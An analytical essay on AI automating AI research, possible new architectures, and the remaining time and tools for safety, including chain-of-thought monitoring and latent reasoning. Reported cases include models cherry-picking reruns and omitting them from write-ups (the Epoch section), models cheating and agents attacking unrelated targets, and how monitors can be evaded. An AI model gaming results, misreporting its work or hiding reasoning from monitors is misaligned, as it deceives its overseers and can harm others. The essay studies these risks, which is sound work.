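| Change | Years left if it happens at S = 1 | Years left if it happens at S = 4 |
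|---|---|---|
| No invention | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| S doubles | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| c doubles | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| p rises from 1.5 to 2 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

A new architecture raises S if it makes today's AI more efficient. It might also raise c if it made experiments quicker to run, and p if it made good ideas run out more slowly. Raising c or p shortens everything that follows, and a rise in p matters more the later it comes.

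All this holds only if p is above 1. At exactly 1, a doubling saves 0.69 years whenever it happens. Below 1, a late invention saves more time than an early one, because ordinary progress is slowing down. If p is 0.5, a doubling brings every later level 0.83 years closer when S is 1, and 1.66 years closer when S is 4.

### Estimates of its strength

The most detailed attempt to estimate the feedback is *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a March 2025 paper from the research group Forethought. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider AI that can do the whole job of AI research, from choosing the questions to training the next system. They argue that the feedback could then be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

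The important quantity is r, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles once. If AI does all the research, effort is proportional to S. Calling the total effort R, we have S = R^r and dR/dt = S, and together these give

p = 2 − 1/r

So progress keeps speeding up only if r is above 1. Forethought uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with a middle value of about 1.2.

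| r | p | Share of the time left that a doubling of S saves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.5 | Growth slows, so there is no such date |
| 1.2 | 1.17 | 11% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 29% |
| 3.6 | 1.72 | 39% |

In the example above, where p is 1.5, progress therefore accelerates faster than it would at Forethought's middle value of 1.2. At 1.2, the feedback is only just strong enough to keep progress accelerating. The range also includes values too low for that, at which progress would speed up at first and then slow down, even if AI did all its own research.

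A later paper, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulates what happens after AI takes over the research. It attributes half of recent AI progress to more compute and half to better software, then holds compute fixed and simulates only the software progress. The simulation suggests that even without more compute, AI would probably make more than three years' worth of progress in less than one year, but that more than ten years' worth is somewhat unlikely. These results depend on estimates of r that come from the records of human researchers, because nobody has measured how quickly AI researchers would run out of ideas.

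### Experiments and scarce compute

The main objection is that researchers have to test their ideas to find better algorithms, and the tests need chips. If a lab had a million AI researchers but no more chips than before, the researchers might spend their time waiting to run tests.

A common way to express this is to let the speed of research depend on the square root of labour multiplied by compute. With the same compute, a hundred times as much labour then makes research only ten times as fast. In the model, suppose that r is 2 and AI does all the research, so that p would be 1.5 if only labour mattered. If compute counts equally and stays fixed, p falls to 1. The explosion becomes ordinary exponential growth. At Forethought's middle value of 1.2, p would fall to 0.67 and progress would slow down. (Forethought has tried to allow for compute in its range for r, so applying the whole correction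 to that figure is probably too harsh.)

Forethought answers that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a training run that needed 1,000 chips last year needs 100 this year, the lab can do ten times as many runs with the same hardware. If the compute needed per experiment fell by the same factor that S rose, the figure would return to the full 1.5.

That answer is good for experiments that aim at a fixed level of performance. It is weaker for inventions that help only at large scale. Researchers have to test those inventions near the size of the largest training runs, and labs tend to use efficiency gains to make the largest runs more capable rather than cheaper. The objection therefore matters most for an invention like the transformer, whose advantage grew with compute, and least for small improvements that show up in a small test.

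### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Until the autumn of 2026, the public evidence on this feedback was mostly theory and company statements. From August 12 to October 29, METR sent the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to Anthropic. METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5.

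METR's estimate of a doubled pace rests partly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the comparison period, which began in March 2024, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The 95% interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If the 80% applies to the extra pace, then without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

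Reasoning models arrived during the comparison period, so Anthropic seems to have doubled a pace that was already fast. But the ratio drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look too steep. Other companies may also tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that Anthropic's public models could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old rate, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better versions of itself. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Ryan Greenblatt, who was sceptical of Byrnes's sudden jump, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15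 to 1.3 times in 2026.

Outsiders can't check more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

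Even if the estimate is right, a doubled pace doesn't prove that the speed-up compounds. If AI tools doubled c once and p were exactly 1, progress would become twice as fast and stay at that pace. Evidence of compounding would be a pace that kept rising as AI's share of the work grew, for instance from twice the old rate to three or four times. METR compared only one earlier period with one later one, which isn't enough to distinguish a one-time doubling from a continuing rise.

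### How much faster the researchers have become

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, thinks the doubling reflects a much larger speed-up in software progress (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Progress comes from both better software and more compute. If each used to contribute half and compute is growing no faster than before, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double, since 1.5 + 0.5 is twice 0.5 + 0.5. Cotra gives a range of 2 to 3 times for the software speed-up.

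Software research in turn needs both labour and experiments. Under the square-root rule, if compute keeps growing at the same rate, tripling the speed of software research takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times. Easy improvements also run out faster, so labour has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra arrives at a labour speed-up of very roughly 10, which she compares to a "time warp bubble" in which each researcher gets ten days for every day outside. Anthropic's staff put their own labour speed-up at about 12.

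The agreement between 10 and 12 is weak evidence, because Cotra's answer could easily have been 4 or 20, and people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a better kind of evidence. METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, then gave everyone eight hours to make the same training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

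Anthropic released those two models four months apart. If every four months brought another 1.8-fold speed-up, researchers would become almost six times as fast in a year. The pilot directly measured the first link in the feedback loop, from better AI to faster research. But it was small and covered one task with a single number to improve, and a researcher's job also includes deciding which script is worth improving.

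Research work other than writing code may limit the gain from faster coding. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Suppose that writing code used to take half of a researcher's time and that AI makes it eight times as fast. A job that took eight hours would now take four and a half, so the researcher would be only 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the researcher would be only twice as fast. A commenter on Kwa's post about Anthropic's figure pointed out that, in this case, the amount of code couldn't more than double either, unless people were writing more code for each result. Another commenter said this had happened on their team, which could test more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often.

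So writing eight times as much code could come with a modest gain in research, or a large one if AI has also sped up the planning, reading and analysis. Cotra's calculation is the better guide because it doesn't depend on the amount of code, but it has all the uncertainty of METR's estimate and also assumes that AI caused the change.

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. The simple model gives an idea of what that would take. The time left can also be written as

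time left = 1 / ((p − 1) × g)

where g is the current growth rate of S. If software used to improve 2.8-fold a year and now improves three times as fast on a logarithmic scale, that is 22-fold a year, and g is 3.1. With p at 1.5, eight months remain. With p at 1.17, Forethought's middle value, 23 months remain, and with p at 1 there is no date at all. "Within a year" needs p to be above about 1.3.

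That is possible, but it is on the high side of Forethought's estimates, and the formula assumes that AI already does all the research. METR found that AI can't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". Until it can, people will still do some of the research, and their number doesn't grow with S. The feedback is probably weaker now than the formula implies and will get stronger as people do less of the work.

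### What the companies report

Anthropic has quickly moved towards METR's view. The threshold in its safety policy is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if the cause is plausibly AI rather than more compute.

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said that AI had sped up the company's research significantly but had not doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below a twofold speed-up. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a figure above 2 seemed plausible. METR used the private figures to calculate a value of 1.97 for one of the leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's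 Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

At the start of November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. On November 10, it announced in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A few days earlier, Cotra had concluded from METR's measurements that the observed pace was already enough to meet the threshold.

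Anthropic expects its next models to speed up research more than its current ones, which bears on compounding because it predicts that the feedback will get stronger. Anthropic knows more about those models than anyone outside the company. But it was also about to sell shares, and investors might like to hear that progress is speeding up, so its statement is weaker evidence than a measurement would be.

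Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own progress in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and more investment by the organisation.

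Less than two months later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he meant AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. Both statements could be true, although this one sounds like a reversal. If ideas are getting harder to find, a lab may need more and more help from AI just to keep its progress steady. AI would then be a major factor in the gains without speeding them up, which is what the model predicts when p is close to 1. Alternatively, the lab may really have sped up in November, and an interview isn't enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

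Part of the difference between the two companies could also come from their using different benchmarks, since Anthropic's doubling appears on its own index and shrinks to a factor of 1.4 when METR includes other developers. It would be surprising if one company had a strong feedback and another, with similar tools and more chips, had none. AI is most likely speeding up research at both, by somewhere between an undetectable amount and a doubling.

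### Whether AI can make the breakthrough itself

Speeding up many small improvements is enough to make the trend steeper. Finding a successor to the transformer is a different kind of task, and the best public test of something like it went badly for AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes how Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new training method. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. People had published SDPO in a recent paper that neither of the two models had seen.

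GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But it made training much slower, and with equal training time it achieved only 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods the model knew. Claude Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly the same training run many times and keeping the best scores. If a useless method's score varies by about one point from run to run, the best of ten runs will on average be one and a half points above its true level, which can easily be mistaken for a small discovery. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but hardly mentioned them in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out entirely. A lab then needs people to check every result, which takes up the time that AI was supposed to save.

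The models had trouble implementing the idea as well as coming up with it. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out while Epoch was preparing its results, and both had apparently seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the method without mentioning its source. Fable 5.1 tried to build the method, got several bad results and gave up. Neither matched the original, and Fable 5 didn't either when Epoch gave it the paper.

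*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar outcome from July. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. They completed all the engineering without help, but the people who wrote the papers graded the results and rejected both.

Three research questions are a small sample, and labs now have stronger models than the ones tested. Owen and Bye say that progress has been exceptionally fast and that models from a year earlier would have done far worse. Still, SDPO is a modest invention that improves one stage of training and doesn't change the architecture. A system that can't find it in 3,000 chip-hours is unlikely to find an architecture as important as the transformer with the same budget.

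These results fit Byrnes's 2025 prediction that language models would be only helpful tools for the people looking for a new method. But one of his examples is out of date. He cited the Riemann hypothesis as a problem that stays open despite a large reward, and in November 2026 somebody used AI to prove it. His point about rewards still holds, since the prize had been on offer for 26 years. However, it is now harder to argue that AI will fail to solve a problem because people have failed to solve it for generations.

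A new learning method might still be harder for AI to find than a famous theorem is to prove. Mathematicians had stated the Riemann hypothesis precisely, and a program can check a proof. Nobody can state precisely what the missing algorithm would have to do, and the only way to check a candidate is to train it. Byrnes also expects a good candidate to look worse than a language model for most of its development. If so, an AI that drops an approach after a few bad results, as Fable 5.1 did with a method known to work, would drop this one too.

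However, Byrnes's own estimates imply that the search is unusually well suited to AI. If a brain-like method needs only about ten data-centre chips for a couple of weeks, the shortage of compute for experiments would hardly matter, and a large company could let AI try thousands of candidates at once. AI could also read all of the 100,000 or so papers about the brain that Byrnes recommends as a source of hints, which no person can do. His upper limit for the work is 30 person-years, or two years for 15 people. If Cotra's tenfold speed-up applied, those two years would shrink to about ten weeks. Byrnes would deny that it applies, because he doesn't think language models can keep building new ideas on other new ideas. But his guess that the next paradigm is 5 to 25 years away barely allows for the possibility that he is wrong about this.

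A version of Epoch's experiment could test the dispute more directly. An evaluator could ask AI for an architecture whose loss falls faster with compute than the transformer's does, and check the answer at several small sizes. Small sizes could be enough because the transformer's great advantage over the LSTM was that its loss fell faster with compute, and Gundlach and colleagues could measure this with very small networks. AI does best on clear, checkable goals like this one. Repeated failure would support Byrnes. A success would probably be worth more to the company that achieved it than any benchmark score, so the company might not make it public for some time.

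## What the speed-up means for the time left to make AI safe

If a company found a successor to the transformer and kept it secret, people working on AI safety would have less time to prepare for it. They might also lose some of their tools, because methods that make today's models safer may not work on a different kind of model, even if it is no more capable than people expected from the trend.

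GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a mild example. Its overall ability was almost exactly on trend. It scored 166 on the ECI, and extending the line through earlier reasoning models to September gives about 165. But Davies and Bearman (2026) write in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the model by reading its reasoning.

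### Time for a 12-month task

Suppose AI will reach a dangerous level in three years on its present trend, and researchers need 12 months to develop and test a way to tell when a model is deceiving them. The table shows how a breakthrough today would change the time available.

| Effect of the breakthrough | Months until the dangerous level | Months to spare |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 24 |
| One-off gain worth 10 months | 26 | 14 |
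| Slope doubles | 18 | 6 |
| New curve that gets there in nine months | 9 | −3 |

The ten-month saving is the earlier estimate for an invention as large as the transformer. The nine months for the new curve are only an example. Byrnes's own range for the jump is about a week to two years, and two years would leave more time than the doubled slope does.

People may also take a while to notice that progress has sped up. If ECI scores used to rise 14 points a year and now rise 28, they would take about five months to get six points above the old trend, the width of the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5. Researchers who waited for that much evidence before starting a 12-month task would have 13 months left to finish it. With the kind of jump Byrnes expects, they would have no hope of finishing in time.

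With a faster trend, an invention takes away fewer months, but the spare time shrinks even more. If all progress had run twice as fast from the start, the dangerous level would be 18 months away, and the one-off gain would bring it five months closer instead of ten. The spare time would then fall from six months to one. At the slower pace, it falls from 24 months to 14, which is still plenty.

Some forecasters think the spare time is already that short. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) suggested in November that the median date for superintelligence might be early 2028 if nobody slows AI down. That was about 15 months away, so a 12-month task would have had about three months to spare. Jurkovic relies heavily on METR's study of Anthropic, and also cites Greenblatt's observation that AI already speeds up research as much as it does in about March 2027 of the *AI 2027* scenario.

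These calculations assume that safety work stays at its present speed. If AI also doubled the speed of safety research, the 12-month task would take six months, and there would be 12 months to spare even with the doubled slope. Experiments on models might well speed up that much. But governments would still need time to pass laws and negotiate with each other, and researchers can't shorten a year-long study of how people use a model.

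### The months that Anthropic's proposals would buy

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Amodei (2026) argued in September that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to work on alignment, meaning getting AI to act as people intend. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about deception or loss of control from the weak models of the time. He compares studying those problems in such models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

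At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a complete stop but called for slowing down enough to get through this stage safely. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement. The delay's stated purpose was to give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and no incident had prompted it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that he said the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

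The six-week delay may slow AI by much less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pre-training and would have used its chips for later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't tell whether that is the case. Six weeks could still be useful for securing the weights, even if dangerous AI arrives almost as soon.

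Amodei also proposed a rule that would affect research more directly. For 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model, a company couldn't use it to improve future models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested 60-day and 14-day waits in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, Lifland's group. They found that the 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and the 14-day wait by 37 days.

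Each 60-day wait delays progress by much less than 60 days because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose every new model makes research 30% faster than the last. In 60 days with the old model, researchers get as much done as they would in 46 days with the new one, so they lose 14 days. Nine such waits would delay progress by about four months in total.

Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. This matches Gould and Bostock's result, but that adds little because both come from the same group's modelling. Four months is far short of Amodei's year or two. Lifland thinks even a year or two would be too short, and that making the risk very small would take many years and an agreement with China. Häggström (2026), in *Dario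 Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day version hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of models might be enough to reach a critical level. Even if all research stopped during each wait, six waits of 14 days would add only 12 weeks.

One invention as large as the transformer could cancel all the time gained from the 60-day rule, even at double the earlier rate of progress. But the rule would delay progress more if AI improved suddenly than if it improved gradually. If a new model made research ten times as fast, waiting 60 days to use it would delay research by 54 days, nearly four times as much as in the 30% case. The rule would do little to delay the jump Byrnes fears, though, because that jump wouldn't depend on AI doing the research.

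### What a model's written reasoning reveals

A reasoning model's written working is called its chain of thought. A company can have another AI read this text and flag anything suspicious. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called this a new but fragile opportunity for AI safety. The paper had about 40 authors, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

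Models that cheat on a task have written things like "Let's hack" in their reasoning. Developers often reward only the final answer during reinforcement learning, so the model is under little direct pressure to make its reasoning look good. The reasoning can therefore reveal intentions that the model has learned to keep out of its answers.

On hard tasks, a transformer has to write down intermediate results. It passes each token through a stack of layers, and information can move up the stack and across to later tokens. But only a written token can carry information from the top of the stack back to the bottom. A network with 100 layers can therefore do at most about 100 steps in a row without writing. To work out a plan that takes 1,000 steps in a row, it must write at least nine times along the way. People can usually understand the text because the model learned to write by predicting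 what people wrote.

This protection has gaps. Korbak and colleagues warn that a model could write harmless-looking reasoning while doing the incriminating part internally, and that some harmful acts need little reasoning. On easier tasks, models tend to write out their reasoning even though they don't need to, and a future model might stop doing so if it detected that it was being monitored.

Even so, the written reasoning can be very useful. In 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents launched cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task, including the AI company Hugging Face. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI said its system for monitoring written reasoning would probably have caught the agents if it had been running.

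### Reasoning in numbers instead of words

A different architecture could let a language model reason without writing its reasoning down. At each step, the model has an internal state of thousands of numbers. It normally reduces this state to one token, which becomes part of the input for the next step. In latent reasoning, it passes the numbers directly to the next step.

Developers have a good reason to want models that pass on their whole internal state instead of a single token. Choosing one token from a list of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits of information, while a state of 5,000 numbers with 16 bits each could hold up to 80,000 bits. A model that passes on the whole state can keep half-formed ideas and alternatives that it would have to drop to choose a word. But neither a person nor an AI trained to read English can read those numbers.

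*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) measures how much hidden reasoning a design allows by finding the longest chain of computation that never passes through text rooted in human language. The table gives rough figures for three designs with 100 layers.

| Design | Longest hidden chain |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 100 steps |
| Looped transformer that runs its layers four times per token | 400 steps |
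| Transformer that passes its internal state on for 10,000 tokens | 1,000,000 steps |

Sheffield and colleagues find that this depth has grown slowly in models with published weights, mostly because newer models have more layers. It would probably keep growing slowly if companies simply built larger transformers. Passing on the internal state would raise it enormously.

Researchers have already built small versions of such designs. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) describes one that feeds its internal state into the next step with almost no extra computation per token. It also lists at least five related designs, most from the same year. Davies and Bearman say nobody has confirmed latent reasoning in any leading model. They think competition could push companies towards it, because it might make models cheaper and more capable.

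Astra may be a partial step in that direction. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, describes reports that it uses "recurrent depth", another name for looping. OpenAI hasn't clearly confirmed this. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the company wants to keep its models' reasoning readable, and that the depth of its present models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra is far closer to the first row of the table than to the last. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki was also one of the researchers who, in the 2025 paper, asked companies to report any loss of readable reasoning.

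Looping by itself may not make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) tested small looped models in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*. More loops made the reasoning less revealing on some tasks when the researchers told the model to hide something, but looped models weren't consistently worse than ordinary ones. The tested models are much weaker than Astra, so the result may not apply to it.

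Ordinary progress also erodes this safety method. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that models that predict text better are also better at reasoning without writing, and that some architectural changes improve this ability too. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor this way as they grow. A new architecture could therefore cause a sudden drop in monitorability, whereas scaling is already reducing it gradually.

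Developers may be able to slow the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) found that training models to keep their reasoning informative helped, even when that reasoning had already become less useful. The study doesn't establish whether the benefit survives further training or a model's attempts to evade monitoring. Such training also can't help if a model doesn't write out its reasoning.

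### Which safety methods would still work

Written reasoning is only one safety method, and Byrnes and Greenblatt disagree about the others. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes predicts that the next paradigm will make alignment much harder and that brain-like AI will be far more likely to scheme and deceive than language models.

One of their examples is MuZero, a 2019 program from Google DeepMind that learned games by trial and error, without human examples. Greenblatt told Byrnes that MuZero and language models both use machine learning and that many safety techniques would work on either. Byrnes found this baffling. A language model picks up human habits along with human language, but a system that learns only from rewards could find strategies that no person would think of or approve of.

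Greenblatt agrees that the two could be very different to align. But he expects three important methods to transfer: reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training strengthens the ones they prefer; interpretability, which is the study of the numbers inside the network; and control, which means limiting and checking what an AI does in case it is untrustworthy. He also expects developers to build language models into any MuZero-like system, which could preserve some readable text.

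Greenblatt is probably right that these safety methods could transfer to a new architecture in principle, but how well they worked would depend on how suddenly it arrived. People can rate outputs only if they can judge them. Control often relies on a weaker, trusted AI to check a stronger one, so it becomes less reliable as the gap between them widens. Researchers would also have to work out again what the numbers inside the network mean. They could adapt each method on weak versions of the new system if its capabilities rose gradually, but not if the rise took a few weeks, even if every method would have worked with more time.

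Adapting the methods also takes time. If it adds six months to the 12-month task, the work will take 18 months, which is all the time a doubled slope leaves. Amodei's comparison with bacteria applies here too. If the next system differs from language models as much as Byrnes expects, experiments on language models may teach researchers little about it, so an extra year before anyone builds it would be less useful than one afterwards.

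### Rules based on training compute

Governments can write rules that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Compliance is easy to check because few companies own the data centres that very large training runs need. Such rules also exempt small developers, whose models are usually less capable.

But a fixed compute threshold gets weaker as algorithms improve. Suppose a rule covers training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. If algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient each year, then in three years a run just under the threshold will achieve what would take about 22 times as much compute today. A single invention that made training 7.2 times as efficient would weaken the threshold immediately, and the government would have to lower it to about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations to cover the same level of ability.

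This limit would not cover a method as efficient as the one Byrnes expects. He guesses that it would need about 2 × 10²² operations, one five-thousandth of the limit. He thinks that tens of thousands of people and groups around the world could then train a superintelligence. Knowing where the giant data centres are and what runs in them would help governments only a little. He thinks governments are so unlikely to regulate small experiments and published papers that discussing it is a waste of time.

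Compute rules would work better in Greenblatt's scenario. If the first working version needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations, as in the example of an algorithm a thousand times less efficient than the brain, the rule would cover it. But if the algorithm's efficiency then improved 3.4-fold a year, as KataGo's roughly did, the operations needed for the same system would fall below the limit in about 11 months. Under the rule, a government would get a warning and a short period in which only a few companies could build such a system.

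A rule could instead depend on what a model can do. Amodei wants governments to be able to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. This would also cover models built with an efficient method, but only if somebody tested them, and a government can't require tests of a system it doesn't know about. Lifland prefers limits on the compute that companies use for AI research, which would slow research on language models but not research that needs only ten chips.

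Sheffield and colleagues' measure could fill part of the gap, because a developer can calculate it before training starts, from the architecture and the plans for training and use. A rule could require companies to report any large increase in hidden reasoning, however little compute the model needed. Companies would also have to test the finished model, because ordinary training can make a model's written reasoning less informative without changing the measure.

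### What each view recommends

People who expect a breakthrough to stay within the trend can plan from the trend, as Jurkovic does in his advice to people working on AI safety. Since superintelligence may be little more than a year away, he recommends work that could slow or pause AI development within 6 to 12 months, mainly by persuading AI companies or the government of California. Among technical projects, he favours investigating incidents and measuring how far AI has automated AI research.

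But such a plan depends heavily on correctly predicting when dangerous AI will arrive. If progress stalls until someone finds a new architecture, people will have abandoned five-year projects that they had time to finish. Even if the date is right, they could prepare for a language model with readable reasoning when the dangerous system is not a language model and its reasoning can't be read.

Greenblatt estimates a 10% to 20% chance of a sudden jump worth at least two years of AI progress. That is high enough to justify preparing for one, even though it is unlikely. A company could decide in advance which test results would make it stop, and which researchers and chips it would then move to safety work. A government could keep a team ready to examine an unfamiliar system at short notice.

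However, keeping a reserve means giving something up every month, and it may never be used. Companies a few months ahead of their rivals will be tempted to use it up. It would also be useless if the jump took a week, since people would hardly have time to meet. Reserves make most sense for jumps that take a few months, which is a narrower range than Byrnes allows. The parts that require the least sacrifice, such as agreeing on the conditions for stopping, are worth having anyway.

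Byrnes wants people to study how to align brain-like AI long before it exists, because he expects there will be no time to do so afterwards. Korbak and colleagues make the more limited recommendation that researchers find out how much reasoning different architectures hide, and whether a hybrid could use latent reasoning while keeping some of its thinking readable.

The main objection to Byrnes's plan is that nobody knows what the algorithm will look like, so much of the work could be wasted. Nearly all of it will be wasted if superintelligence comes from language models in 2028. The research could also help someone invent the algorithm sooner. Byrnes complains that people looking for a more powerful paradigm describe their work in words like "controllability" and "robustness". He considers these researchers sincere but mistaken, and expects them to win over campaigners who oppose language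 models.

Both problems are smaller for latent reasoning. The designs already exist, so safety researchers don't have to guess what they will look like, and testing how much of a model's reasoning those designs hide would teach developers little they don't already know. Companies could also use the results soon, because they may have to decide whether to adopt such a design in one of their next few models. Publishing bad results might not stop them, though. OpenAI released Astra knowing that its reasoning was harder to monitor, and Davies and Bearman conclude that reputational pressure may not be enough.
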